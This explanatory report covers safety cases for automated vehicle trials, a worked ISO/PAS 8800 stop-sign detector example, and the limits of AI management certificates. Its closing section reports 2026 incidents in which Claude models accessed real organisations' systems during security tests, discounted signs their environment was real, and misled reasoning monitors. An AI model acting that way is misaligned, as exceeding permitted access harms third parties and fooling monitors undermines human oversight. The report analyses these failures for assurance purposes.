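Annex F deals with systems assembled from separately developed parts. BSI states that assuring the parts is not enough to assure the whole, which needs its own justification. Combining parts can add danger, but it can also make the whole safer than its parts, for example when a gateway blocks attacks that would otherwise reach a vulnerable device.

ISO 26262 describes two situations in which developers combine parts. In the first, a customer and its suppliers agree in writing how to share the work, and the customer remains responsible for the overall safety assessment. In the second, a supplier develops a general-purpose part without knowing who will buy it. The standard calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier has to make assumptions about how people will use the part, and each customer has to decide whether those assumptions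 are true.

The table applies this to the invented hospital shuttle.

| Part | Evidence from the supplier | What the shuttle's maker still has to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake controller | A safety case under ISO 26262, assuming a car with a driver | Whether the assumptions hold without a driver, and which devices can send it commands |
| Passenger information screen | None, because it has no safety function | Whether somebody who takes over the screen can reach the brakes |
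| Remote-assistance service | A certificate for the operator's information security management | What the shuttle does if the link fails or carries a false instruction |
| Two obstacle sensors | A failure rate for each | Whether one attack could disable both |

The screen is the easiest part to overlook, because its supplier had no reason to produce safety evidence. By using it in a shuttle, the maker also makes it a more attractive target than the same model in a shop window, because it may give an attacker a route to the vehicle's controls.

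Besides checking the version, the maker should make sure a supplier's evidence is detailed enough and uses terms in the same sense as the rest of the safety case. BSI prefers suppliers to provide their own assurance cases, but accepts that this is not always possible for off-the-shelf products.

The maker also has to check whether the protections work together. A lock that stays shut when it fails keeps intruders out, but it can trap people in a fire. BSI gives the example of a car that automatically calls the emergency services after a crash. A system that is easy to trigger gives the occupants the best chance of help, but it also lets an attacker flood the emergency services with false calls. Blocking suspicious callers reduces that danger but increases the chance of rejecting a real call. A safety case for the car alone might favour the system that is easy to trigger and miss the harm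 to everyone else who needs an ambulance.

Software updates cause a similar conflict. Security engineers want to fix a weakness before somebody exploits it, while safety engineers want to assess every change before it reaches a vehicle. BSI advises organisations to have enough people available to review and update the assurance case, so that this work does not unduly delay security fixes.

### Safety cases for vehicle trials under PAS 1881

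PAS 1881, *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (Fowler, 2020), covers operational safety, meaning how a vehicle interacts with its route, safety driver, passengers and other road users. It excludes system safety, which includes functional safety, functional insufficiencies and cybersecurity. The operational safety case relies on separate assessments of system safety and must summarise who carried them out, how independent the assessors were and which standards they followed.

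The 2020 edition also stated that compliance does not guarantee that the relevant organisations will accept the safety case. Highway authorities, landowners and insurers may want to review it, and each can object to a trial even if its safety case contains every required section. The requirements make it easier to compare safety cases and notice missing information, but meeting them does not show that the evidence for a particular junction is convincing.

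BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicles* (2022) added requirements for a safety management system and applied to all levels of driving automation. The current edition, *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), applies only if a safety driver or operator inside the vehicle monitors it continuously and can intervene immediately. The 2020 edition also covered remote operators, so a trial supervised from a control room could have used that edition but is outside the scope of the current edition.

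The 2020 edition required organisers to reduce risks until they were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The 2026 edition keeps this requirement and adds that the trial must present no unreasonable risk. A trial can meet one requirement without meeting the other. A shuttle that has to cross a busy road at a blind bend may present an unreasonable risk even after its organisers have taken every practicable precaution. On an almost empty route, the risk may be reasonable even though the organisers have neglected to put up a cheap warning sign.

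#### Hazards

The 2020 edition required a risk assessment that identifies all potentially hazardous scenarios, so far as is reasonably practicable. For public roads, it also required a safety assessment of the route. In one of its case studies, a project team walked the route, analysed accident records, used mapping software and consulted local experts. Most of the detail was in notes, which are not binding. The 2026 edition adds requirements for carrying out route assessments, so that their results are used in the risk assessment.

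A route assessment can find hazards that the standards for vehicle electronics miss, such as the shuttle blocking an ambulance. Fowler listed hospitals among the high-risk areas that a route assessment might identify, and required organisers to consult the emergency services about their emergency plan. In a trial on the hospital's roads, an ambulance driver would very likely mention the problem.

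#### Monitoring

Under the 2020 edition, the safety case has to explain how the organisers will monitor its assumptions during the trial. For example, they might assume that the safety driver can take over within two seconds. If recordings show that drivers need three seconds late in a shift, the safety case is wrong even though nobody has been hurt. The organisers also have to record near misses, define which incidents would stop the trial, and name somebody responsible for compliance with the safety case.

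The 2026 edition adds a method for deciding which incidents and near misses need a response first. It also adds requirements for how organisations review and approve safety cases, and how they develop and review their safety management systems.

#### Change

Fowler required organisers to classify every change by its effect on safety, keep a record, check the system's performance before resuming on public roads, and watch for later effects. Changes to the handover between software and safety driver need particular attention. This procedure might not reveal an unexpected interaction like the one that sent Waymo's cars past school buses, but it does require somebody to keep looking after the release, when such interactions often appear.

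Organisers now face additional requirements when they modify the base vehicle, the ordinary car or bus to which they add the automated system. In a case study in the 2020 edition, the project had to make sure that no equipment was mounted where it could injure someone or obstruct an airbag. A car that passed its crash tests before the conversion might protect its occupants less well afterwards, so the original compliance is no longer sufficient evidence.

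The 2026 edition also requires evidence that the controls for overriding the automated system are robust and well designed. In 2020, Fowler noted that a safety operator with an emergency override can effectively manage some cybersecurity risks in a prototype. This works only if an attacker cannot also disable the override. A mechanical connection to the brakes would be good evidence that the override is independent of the automated system, while a button that sends a message over that system's network would be poor evidence.

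### What the two documents leave open

Both standards have limits. PAS 11281 covers security risks that affect safety, so compliance with it is no evidence that a shuttle will avoid braking hard for a plastic bag. PAS 1881 relies on other assessments for that hazard. Its 2020 edition required organisers who use AI to demonstrate that the AI's decisions are reliable and safe, and that the training data represent the conditions of the trial, but it did not specify how to demonstrate either. BSI deals with AI in more detail in a use case for ISO/PAS 8800 and in BS EN 18286.

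The way these documents were developed does not establish how well they work, either. BSI derived PAS 11281 from a top-level claim about acceptable risk and from existing principles for cars, railways, nuclear plants and other infrastructure. Fowler reports that organisers applied the framework behind PAS 1881 to several trials and refined it with what they learned. That experience is useful, but it does not show that trials following the framework have fewer accidents than other trials.

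Both are also specific to road transport. A company that makes surgical robots could use the questions about shared weaknesses and combined parts, but it would have to justify them for an operating theatre. Citing compliance would provide little evidence that its robots are safe.

Even within road transport, the limits on what each standard covers leave gaps. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice* for vehicle trials, organisers should develop a safety case and consider PAS 1881. The code describes compliance with it as one of many possible steps to minimise risk, and compliance does not guarantee immunity from liability. The November 2023 version allows the safety operator to be outside the vehicle, an arrangement PAS 1881 no longer covers. The Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) lists a further update in June 2026 to simplify and clarify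 the requirements for safety drivers, so organisers need to check the latest wording.

Pilots without a safety driver follow a separate process, described in the UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*. If the maker removed the safety driver after a successful trial at the hospital, PAS 1881 would no longer apply, but ambulances would still need a clear route. The maker should carry the trial's list of hazards into the new safety case and reassess every entry that relied on the driver to intervene.

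## Worked example: a stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 provides a framework for arguing that an AI component in a road vehicle is safe, but it does not set the level of performance the component must reach. The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on either the process or the product. Compliance therefore depends on an argument that developers write for their own project. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, worked through such an argument for BSI, using the part of a self-driving car that finds road signs in video camera images.

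### From missed signs to requirements

Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, so the process begins with safety requirements that engineers have already derived for the whole vehicle. They decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles and estimate how many it will encounter in that distance. Dividing the first number by the second gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera takes many frames as the car approaches a sign, so the software has several chances to detect it. The engineers also use the car's top speed and its braking in poor road conditions to calculate how early it needs to detect a sign.

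The result is three requirements for the detector:

- It must correctly detect a stop sign on the car's route in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign.
- It must report a stop sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The limit on false detections follows the wording in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same example. The BSI version forbids false detections "with a probability > 99% per frame", which read literally would allow them in 99% of frames.

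Hawkins does not give the permitted number of missed signs or show how to calculate the 95% from it. A real safety case would need both, and ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply them. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component.

### Mean average precision

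Developers need a requirement they can test on labelled images, and Hawkins uses mean average precision (mAP). The detector draws a box around each sign it finds, names the type of sign and gives a confidence score. Testers compare the box with one a person has drawn. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area the boxes cover, a ratio called intersection over union. If both boxes are 10 pixels square and one is 2 pixels to the right of the other, the ratio is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67. A detection counts as correct if the ratio is above a chosen cutoff.

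Precision is the share of reported signs that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Accepting detections with lower confidence scores raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under a graph of precision against recall, with a maximum of 1. Mean average precision is normally the mean of this area over all types of sign.

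The first machine-learning requirement is an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The second is to achieve this across the following conditions.

| Condition | Levels |
| --- | --- |
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

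### Data, training and the haze test

The developers in the example have about 52,000 images from German roads, showing 43 classes of sign. Five requirements govern the data:

1. The images must be representative of those from the car's own camera.
2. They must show signs found on British roads.
3. Each box must contain the whole sign, including any hidden part.
4. Every type of sign must have the same number of images.
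5. The images must cover each viable combination of the listed conditions.

The developers remove signs that do not apply in Britain, merge some rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. They find too few images with heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. They use a mathematical model to produce fog and generative AI to produce rain and glare.

They then train many versions of YOLO, a widely used object detector, starting from a network developed for a self-driving truck. They set aside 20% of the images in each class for testing and choose a version with a good balance between missed signs and false detections. People who took no part in development prepare a separate set of images for the final verification. This set includes deliberately difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

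Fog is especially hard for this car's camera, so the verifiers add increasing amounts of artificial haze. They use a method from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, which blends every pixel with a haze colour:

New pixel = (1 − haze level) × original pixel + haze level × haze colour

At haze level 0 the picture is unchanged, and at level 1 it is a single solid colour. Hawkins reports that the chosen model's mAP stayed at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5.

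That figure illustrates the method but is poor evidence about any real detector. Paterson and colleagues (2025) call the equivalent graph an "illustrative example". The chosen model is named "3b", but it is unclear whether it is the model 3B in the *DeepCert* paper, which classifies small cropped pictures of speed-limit signs and does not have to find them in a road scene. *DeepCert* can also prove mathematically that a network withstands a given amount of haze, but the paper does this for only 30 images and two small networks.

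### Which work product supports which claim

ISO/PAS 8800 lists the work products each phase should produce. In the use case, these work products and the developers' records become evidence in the assurance argument.

| Claim | Work product or record | Content in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The detector's requirements reflect what the car needs | Input space definition and AI safety requirements | The three vehicle-derived requirements, the mAP threshold and the list of conditions |
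| The data are suitable | Dataset requirements and the results of checking them | The five data requirements, and the shortage of heavy rain |
| The developers chose a suitable model | Model development log and internal test results | The reasons for using YOLO and for starting from the truck's network |
| The detector meets its requirements on new images | Verification report | Tests on the independent images, including the haze test |
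| The detector meets its safety requirements in the car | Validation report | Not part of the example |

A reviewer can use this structure to trace the haze result back to a requirement for the vehicle. But each step also needs an argument that the evidence is sufficient. The calculations below do not come from Hawkins or ISO.

### Signs missed in every frame

Suppose the camera takes 20 frames of each stop sign. If the detector misses 5% of signs in all 20 frames and finds the rest in all 20, it is right in 95% of frames and meets the requirement. But it will completely miss five of every 100 stop signs the car passes.

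If the misses were instead independent, with a 5% chance of a miss in each frame, the chance of missing the same sign in all 20 frames would be 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. The same score could therefore come from a very dangerous detector or from one that would practically never miss a sign in every frame.

In practice, one cause can produce errors in every frame, as low sun could for the shuttle's pedestrian detector. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) treats position errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame, but not those caused by how an oncoming car's surface reflects light. Errors caused by a faded stop sign, or by a branch in front of one, are more like the reflection errors.

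False detections can also come in runs. At 25 frames per second, an advertisement that looks like a stop sign for four seconds produces 100 false detections. This could happen every seven minutes without breaking the 1% limit. Software that waits for several detections before braking would filter out isolated errors but not the advertisement.

A better requirement would limit consecutive errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a car is approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. For stop signs, engineers could calculate how many consecutive misses would leave the car too little room to brake, then limit the share of signs on which that happens. Testers would have to report results per sign as well as per frame.

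### Three requirements in one score

An mAP of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector meets the 95% requirement. Suppose it finds 90% of stop signs, never finds the rest and makes no false detections. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, although it misses twice as many signs as the vehicle requirement allows.

The score is also a poor measure of position. If a predicted box lies inside the true box but is 10% too narrow and 10% too short, the intersection over union of the two boxes is 0.81, which many tests would count as correct. A car that judged distance only from the sign's apparent size would then place a sign 80 metres away at about 89 metres, an error of 9 metres when the limit is 1.2 metres. The mAP requirement does not include a cutoff for intersection over union, so it is unclear how accurate the boxes have to be.

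Hawkins recognises that developers have to justify the threshold against all three original requirements. For position, the proposed check is that every box that fails the image test also fails the distance test. The safety case instead needs evidence that every box that passes the image test is within 1.2 metres. The simplest solution is to report missed signs, false detections and position errors separately, and use mAP only to compare candidate models.

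### Combinations of conditions

Three of the listed conditions have four levels and the other three have three, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations for each class of sign. Across 43 classes, that makes 74,304. The developers can remove the combinations that are not viable, but the starting number is well above the 52,000 images collected. An average class has only about 1,200 images, fewer than the 1,728 combinations for stop signs alone.

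Checking one condition at a time can hide the shortage. A collection may have thousands of images in heavy rain and thousands in the dark but none in both. Developers who cannot cover every combination can at least cover every pair. There are only 183 pairs of levels, and a single image covers 15 of them. Covering every pair would still miss some difficult combinations of three conditions, so the hard cases that the verifiers add on expert advice are worth keeping.

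The number of images also exaggerates the variety of signs. Hawkins does not name the source of the data, but the figures match a public collection that *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes. It has 51,840 images in 43 classes, with 30 images of each physical sign. That is 1,728 signs, or about 40 per class. (The number of combinations is also 1,728, by coincidence.) If a detector found all of 40 stop signs, testers could be 95% confident only that it would entirely miss fewer than about 7% of such signs. Having 30 images of each sign does not improve that figure much.

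If this is the collection, it also contains no night driving, because Stallkamp and colleagues recorded it in the daytime. Its images are crops around single signs, whereas a detector has to search a whole scene. The companion collection of whole scenes has only 900 images, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*.

How developers divide the images also matters. Stallkamp and colleagues kept all pictures of one sign in the same set, because otherwise the training and test sets would not be independent. The use case does not specify whether its developers did this when they set aside 20% of the images. If they chose individual images at random, practically every sign in the internal test would also have appeared in training. The separate verification images could reveal the problem if they show different signs.

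### How thick the fog was

A haze level of 0.5 sounds severe, but it may correspond to fairly light fog. Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe the level as a "proxy" for density and apply it equally to the whole picture. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance over which the air removes 95% of a beam of light, which gives a rough conversion:

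Haze level = 1 − 0.05^(distance ÷ visibility)

For a sign 80 metres away, a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. If visibility is 100 metres, the haze level at 80 metres is about 0.91, and it falls to 0.5 only when the car is 23 metres from the sign. The detector could therefore pass the haze test and still detect the sign far too late in thick fog.

The verifiers also want to show that the detector performs at least as well in fog as a competent human driver. The haze graph cannot show this without results for human drivers under the same conditions. It also does not show which haze level counts as "high" fog in the list of conditions.

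### German roads and synthetic rain

German stop signs look much like British ones, so the data suit this task better than reading speed limits, which British signs give in miles per hour. The surroundings differ more. British traffic drives on the left, so signs tend to appear in a different part of the picture. The data also lack the British signs and advertisements that the detector might mistake for a stop sign, and removing irrelevant German signs does not fill that gap. Even if the developers continue to train on German images, they need British road scenes to measure both missed signs and false detections.

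The developers check a random sample of the synthetic rain images for relevance and accuracy. People can judge whether the rain looks realistic, but they may not notice a regular pattern that the detector has learned to ignore. The generator may also leave out effects of real rain, such as drops on the lens and reflections on the road. If the same generator supplies both training and verification images, a good result may show only that the detector can cope with that generator's rain. The best remedy is to reserve real images of heavy rain for verification and compare the results with those for synthetic rain.

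### Altered and hand-held signs

The list of conditions includes damage and hidden areas, but random damage is a poor substitute for deliberate alteration, because a vandal with stickers can try many patterns and keep the one that works. Tests showing that a detector tolerates haze are not evidence that it resists deliberate alteration. In one test by Paterson and colleagues (2021), a small network recognised a sign until the haze level reached about 0.62, but changing each pixel of the same picture by no more than 0.2% of the brightness range made it fail. Stickers cannot change a picture so precisely, so testers would need to photograph altered signs on a real road.

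A stop sign held by a road worker can tilt, move or be partly hidden by an arm. It may also be irrelevant if the worker is carrying it back to a van. None of the listed conditions covers how a sign is mounted or whether anyone is using it to direct traffic.

A measure against false detections could make this hazard worse. Hawkins suggests that a car might use its GPS location to estimate how likely a stop sign is. That would help it ignore an advertisement, but a temporary sign is unlikely to be on the map, so the car could detect the worker's sign correctly and then reject it.

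### What the standard's process would catch

Hawkins states that the use case does not address every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800 and follows only one pass through a process that should be highly iterative. The use case assumes that other work covers hardware failures and faults in the computer that runs the detector, and it presents no results from the detector installed in a car. Some of the gaps are therefore in steps that the example leaves out.

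| Gap | Relevant step in ISO/PAS 8800 | Would it catch the gap? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An mAP of 0.90 allows too many missed signs | Justifying the detailed requirements (clause 9) | Yes, if the developers check each original requirement separately |
| The detector misses some signs in every frame | Validation in the vehicle and safety analysis (clauses 12 and 13) | Probably, if testers count signs as well as frames |
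| Some combinations of conditions have no images | Dataset safety analysis (clause 11) | Probably, but developers must decide how much coverage is enough |
| The detector fails in thick fog | Reporting the conditions in which it misses its requirements (clause 9) | Yes, if somebody relates haze to visibility |
| German or synthetic images are unrepresentative | Dataset validation (clause 11) | Probably, if the developers have real British images for comparison |
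| Somebody alters a sign on purpose | Depends on the vehicle's security analysis | Only if that analysis includes road signs |
| A road worker holds the sign | Depends on the vehicle's hazard analysis | Only if somebody has thought of it, or field data reveal it |

The process handles the fog problem well. Developers must tell the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle about any conditions in which the detector does not meet its requirements. The engineers can then add another sensor or keep the car off the road when visibility is poor. Hawkins gives a limit on fog as an example of a requirement the two teams might renegotiate.

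Hand-held signs are harder to catch because ISO/PAS 8800, like DO-178C, relies on an earlier hazard analysis, which may have considered only permanent signs.

The earlier analysis can also give the detector too low a rating. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hands-off driver-assistance system. An analysis under ISO 26262 assigned the relevant safety goal no automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), only ordinary quality management, because the driver remained responsible. A separate analysis under ISO 21448 still found that the AI could wrongly judge the road suitable and expose people to severe injury. A team developing a sign detector for a car with a driver should therefore check for functional insufficiencies even if the detector has no ASIL.

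## What certificates and standards for AI systems show

Many of the certificates that companies offer as evidence about AI describe the company, whereas the tests in the stop-sign example measured a detector. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI published in late 2023. ISO defines an AI management system as the connected policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation aims to develop, provide or use AI responsibly.

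Suppose the maker of the hospital shuttle buys its pedestrian detector from a supplier that holds this certificate. As with any management system certificate, the auditors may never have examined the detector.

### What the auditors examine

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, combines the two in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

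The scope of a certificate comes from the company's "statement of applicability", which also records the controls it has chosen. In stage 1 of the audit, the auditors review the management system's design on paper, including the AI policy and the risk assessment. In stage 2, they check that the company has put the system into practice and follows its own policies and procedures. They interview staff, watch people work and read records. Smaller surveillance audits follow in the first and second years, and a recertification audit in the third. Every audit report must include a warning that the auditors looked only at a sample of the available information.

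What the auditors can find therefore depends heavily on what the supplier has written. They can discover that nobody ran tests in low sun if the supplier's procedures require those tests, but if the procedures don't mention low sun, the supplier hasn't broken them. The auditors also have to confirm that the supplier has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for, but this helps only if the assessment includes low sun.

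A company may tell the auditors in advance that some material, such as source code or raw data, is too confidential to show them. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that material. A reader of the safety case should ask what the auditors could see.

BSI (2025) presented ISO/IEC 42006 as a protection against a "wild west" of unchecked auditors. Hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance, and many of the services came from AI developers, which raised doubts about their independence. Under the new standard, a certification body may not advise its clients on AI management or carry out their internal audits. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, one year of experience related to AI (which may be part of the four), and 24 hours of relevant training. The audit team as a whole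 must know the technology the certificate covers. These requirements are sensible for someone who checks procedures, but they do not make an auditor an expert on how a new kind of model might fail.

The certificate must state that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". The holder may not use the certification mark in a way that suggests a product has been approved.

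| Entry | What the shuttle's maker should check |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | Whether it includes the development and testing of this detector |
| Version of the statement of applicability | Which controls the supplier left out, and its reasons |
| Start and expiry dates | Whether the certificate is current, and what the latest surveillance audit found |
| Certification body | Whether it is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and whether it still lists the certificate as valid |

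Scope matters most when a certificate belongs to a large company. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists the services its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers and tells customers they are not "automatically certified by association". The shuttle's maker could run all its software on a covered service and still have no evidence about its own development.

In a safety case, the certificate can support the claim that the supplier has a working process for managing the risks of its AI development, but the claim that the detector finds pedestrians needs test results.

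### The presumption of conformity

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, the requirements cover risk management, data quality and governance, logging, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, also need a quality management system.

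The Act leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities initially assume that it has met the corresponding legal requirements. *Harmonised Standards for the European Artificial Intelligence Act* (Harte, 2025) explains that the presumption begins only after the Commission has assessed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can still show that the system breaks the law.

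EN 18286, on quality management, is the first European standard written for the Act. BSI published the British edition in July 2026. In *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that the standard gives companies a presumption of conformity, and EVS, the Estonian standards body, already calls it harmonised. Anyone who relies on the presumption should still check that the Official Journal lists the standard, because publication by a national standards body does not have the same legal effect.

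The letters "EN" can mislead for the same reason. European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in 2026, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) offers the Slovenian edition for sale. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 are not aligned with the Act's requirements for a quality management system. A company can therefore hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without meeting those requirements.

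| Standard | Subject | State in early December 2026 | Presumption of conformity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for providers of high-risk AI | Published | For the quality management duty, once the Official Journal lists it |
| EN 18228 | Risk management for AI | Draft | None yet |
| EN ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management in any organisation | Published | None from its adoption as a European standard |

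The gap in risk management matters most for a safety case. DIN (2026), the German standards body, held a public consultation on the draft of EN 18228, the risk management standard, from 11 September to 11 November. Compliance with EN 18286 does not fill the gap. Adam Leon Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that, by design, the draft of EN 18286 did not make other standards compulsory. It used tables in its annexes to show how they relate. A provider could therefore follow that draft without following the risk management standard.

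An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a claim that a system "complies with the AI Act" may mean only that its provider has prepared for duties that are not yet binding.

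A presumption about one requirement leaves the provider with plenty to do. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, set out the steps for an AI safety component in machinery, as the law stood before the Omnibus. Take a camera system that stops a saw when somebody reaches towards the blade. The provider has to:

1. run a risk management system and a quality management system;
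2. prepare technical documentation that covers the Act's requirements;
3. have a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to assess such products, examine the system;
4. sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

The notified body may ask for the training data, access to the model or further tests. Locherer and colleagues recommend also giving it an assurance argument, because ticking off a long list of requirements is not enough for AI. They note that notified bodies do not yet have an accepted, systematic way to assess AI components.

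Meeting every requirement of the Act shows only that a provider complies with it. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) found no structured argument that meeting the requirements of the Act or the EU's Machinery Regulation makes a product safe, and no stated basis for assuming that those requirements are complete. Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the law, but too loosely to trace a particular safety goal to a particular test. The claim that these laws address every hazard that matters is therefore as hard to support as the same claim about ISO 26262.

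Wolny and colleagues also found that a person detector that stops learning once it is sold might count as high-risk only if no harmonised standard exists for that type of product, because the absence of a standard triggers an outside assessment. The same detector could face stricter or looser duties depending on how quickly a committee finishes the standard, so its classification is poor evidence of how dangerous it is.

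### AIC4 and A5

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security takes a different approach, in which the customer receives a detailed report and has to judge it. The Office's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4) sets minimum requirements for cloud services that use machine learning. It covers security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias, as far as these affect information security. AIC4 extends C5, the Office's general catalogue for cloud services, and a customer usually needs an audit report on each.

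AIC4 is voluntary, and there is no procedure for certifying that a provider meets it. The Office does not choose the auditors or review their reports. It advises customers to request both reports at the start and then regularly, for example every year, and to analyse them in depth. A service that has a report may still not be robust or accurate enough for a particular use, and the customer bears any remaining risk.

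Suppose the shuttle's maker uses a cloud service to predict where visitors will cross the hospital's roads. AIC4 requires the provider to analyse what could happen if its model lacks robustness, take countermeasures and disclose their limits. The AIC4 report might disclose that the provider tested the model only on data from city streets. The maker would then need to run its own tests at the hospital, because filing the report unread would give it no evidence for its safety case.

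The Office says it is an open question how far anyone can audit robustness or explainability. AIC4 also does not focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although the criteria can be adapted to it. This is a considerable limit because developers now train their leading language models partly in this way.

The Office has stopped updating AIC4 while international work on test criteria continues. In July 2026 it published a draft of a broader framework, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5). Consultation on the draft ended on 31 August. According to usd's *A5* (2026), an article by a German security consultancy, A5 is for all providers and operators of AI systems and those who oversee them. Its audit method follows C5 and is based on ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits.

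The first A5 criteria are a baseline module that does not depend on the technology or its application. Their generality makes reports easier to compare, but it also means they cannot include the hazard of a shuttle blocking an ambulance. Until the Office publishes a final version, a safety case that cites an A5 audit should identify it as an audit against a draft.

### Anthropic's certificate and the 2026 incidents

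Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, has published an unusually detailed account of its failures. In September 2026 it assessed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

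Anthropic identified two faults in the models' behaviour, which were biased reasoning, in which a model dismissed or misread evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness, a willingness to continue with a task even when this could cause harm. The company already knew of milder forms of both, but its pre-release tests had not revealed anything this severe. It had never tested models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted limits.

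The incidents also had organisational causes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its first account, attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with the partner. Carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the tests live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. A company-wide security programme that began in April had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

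Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate issued by Schellman, an accredited American certification body. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records an entry for the standard that was created or renewed in October 2025. Certificates normally run for three years, so this one was very probably in force during all the incidents, the first of which occurred in January 2026.

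Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation of its framework for managing risk, including testing and monitoring "to verify systems behave as intended". The audit can support the claim that the company had such a framework, but the auditor did not verify the models' behaviour.

An audit before the incidents could have exposed some of the organisational weaknesses. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ensure that the client's risk assessment includes connections to services partly outside its management system, such as outsourced work. An auditor could have asked who checks that a partner's test environment is closed, and requested the records. Finding no such check would have been useful, even if nobody could predict what a model would do with an open connection.

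This would have required some luck, because the auditors' sample had to include that partner and the certificate's scope had to include tests of unreleased models. Anthropic's help page lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, so readers would need to check whether the scope extends beyond them. The first certificate also predates ISO/IEC 42006 by six months, so its auditors could not have applied the final version.

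The certificate could have shown almost nothing about the models' behaviour. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulation of a similar test. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, but they are direct evidence of a difference between the models that a certificate for the company's management system would not have shown.

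The same problem affects evidence about safeguards. An auditor can confirm that a company monitors its models, but how well the monitoring works matters more. Anthropic ran its new monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning had led them to treat its environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

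Anthropic's direct tests of behaviour before release also missed the problem, so at least one alternative to the certificate did no better.

### Searching for new hazards

Like ISO 21448, a management standard can require a company to look for hazards that are not on any list, which is a good reason to value one where no product standard exists. The AI Act takes the same approach. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* summarises the Act's risk management duty as including the identification of "known and foreseeable risks". ISO/IEC 42006 also requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system.

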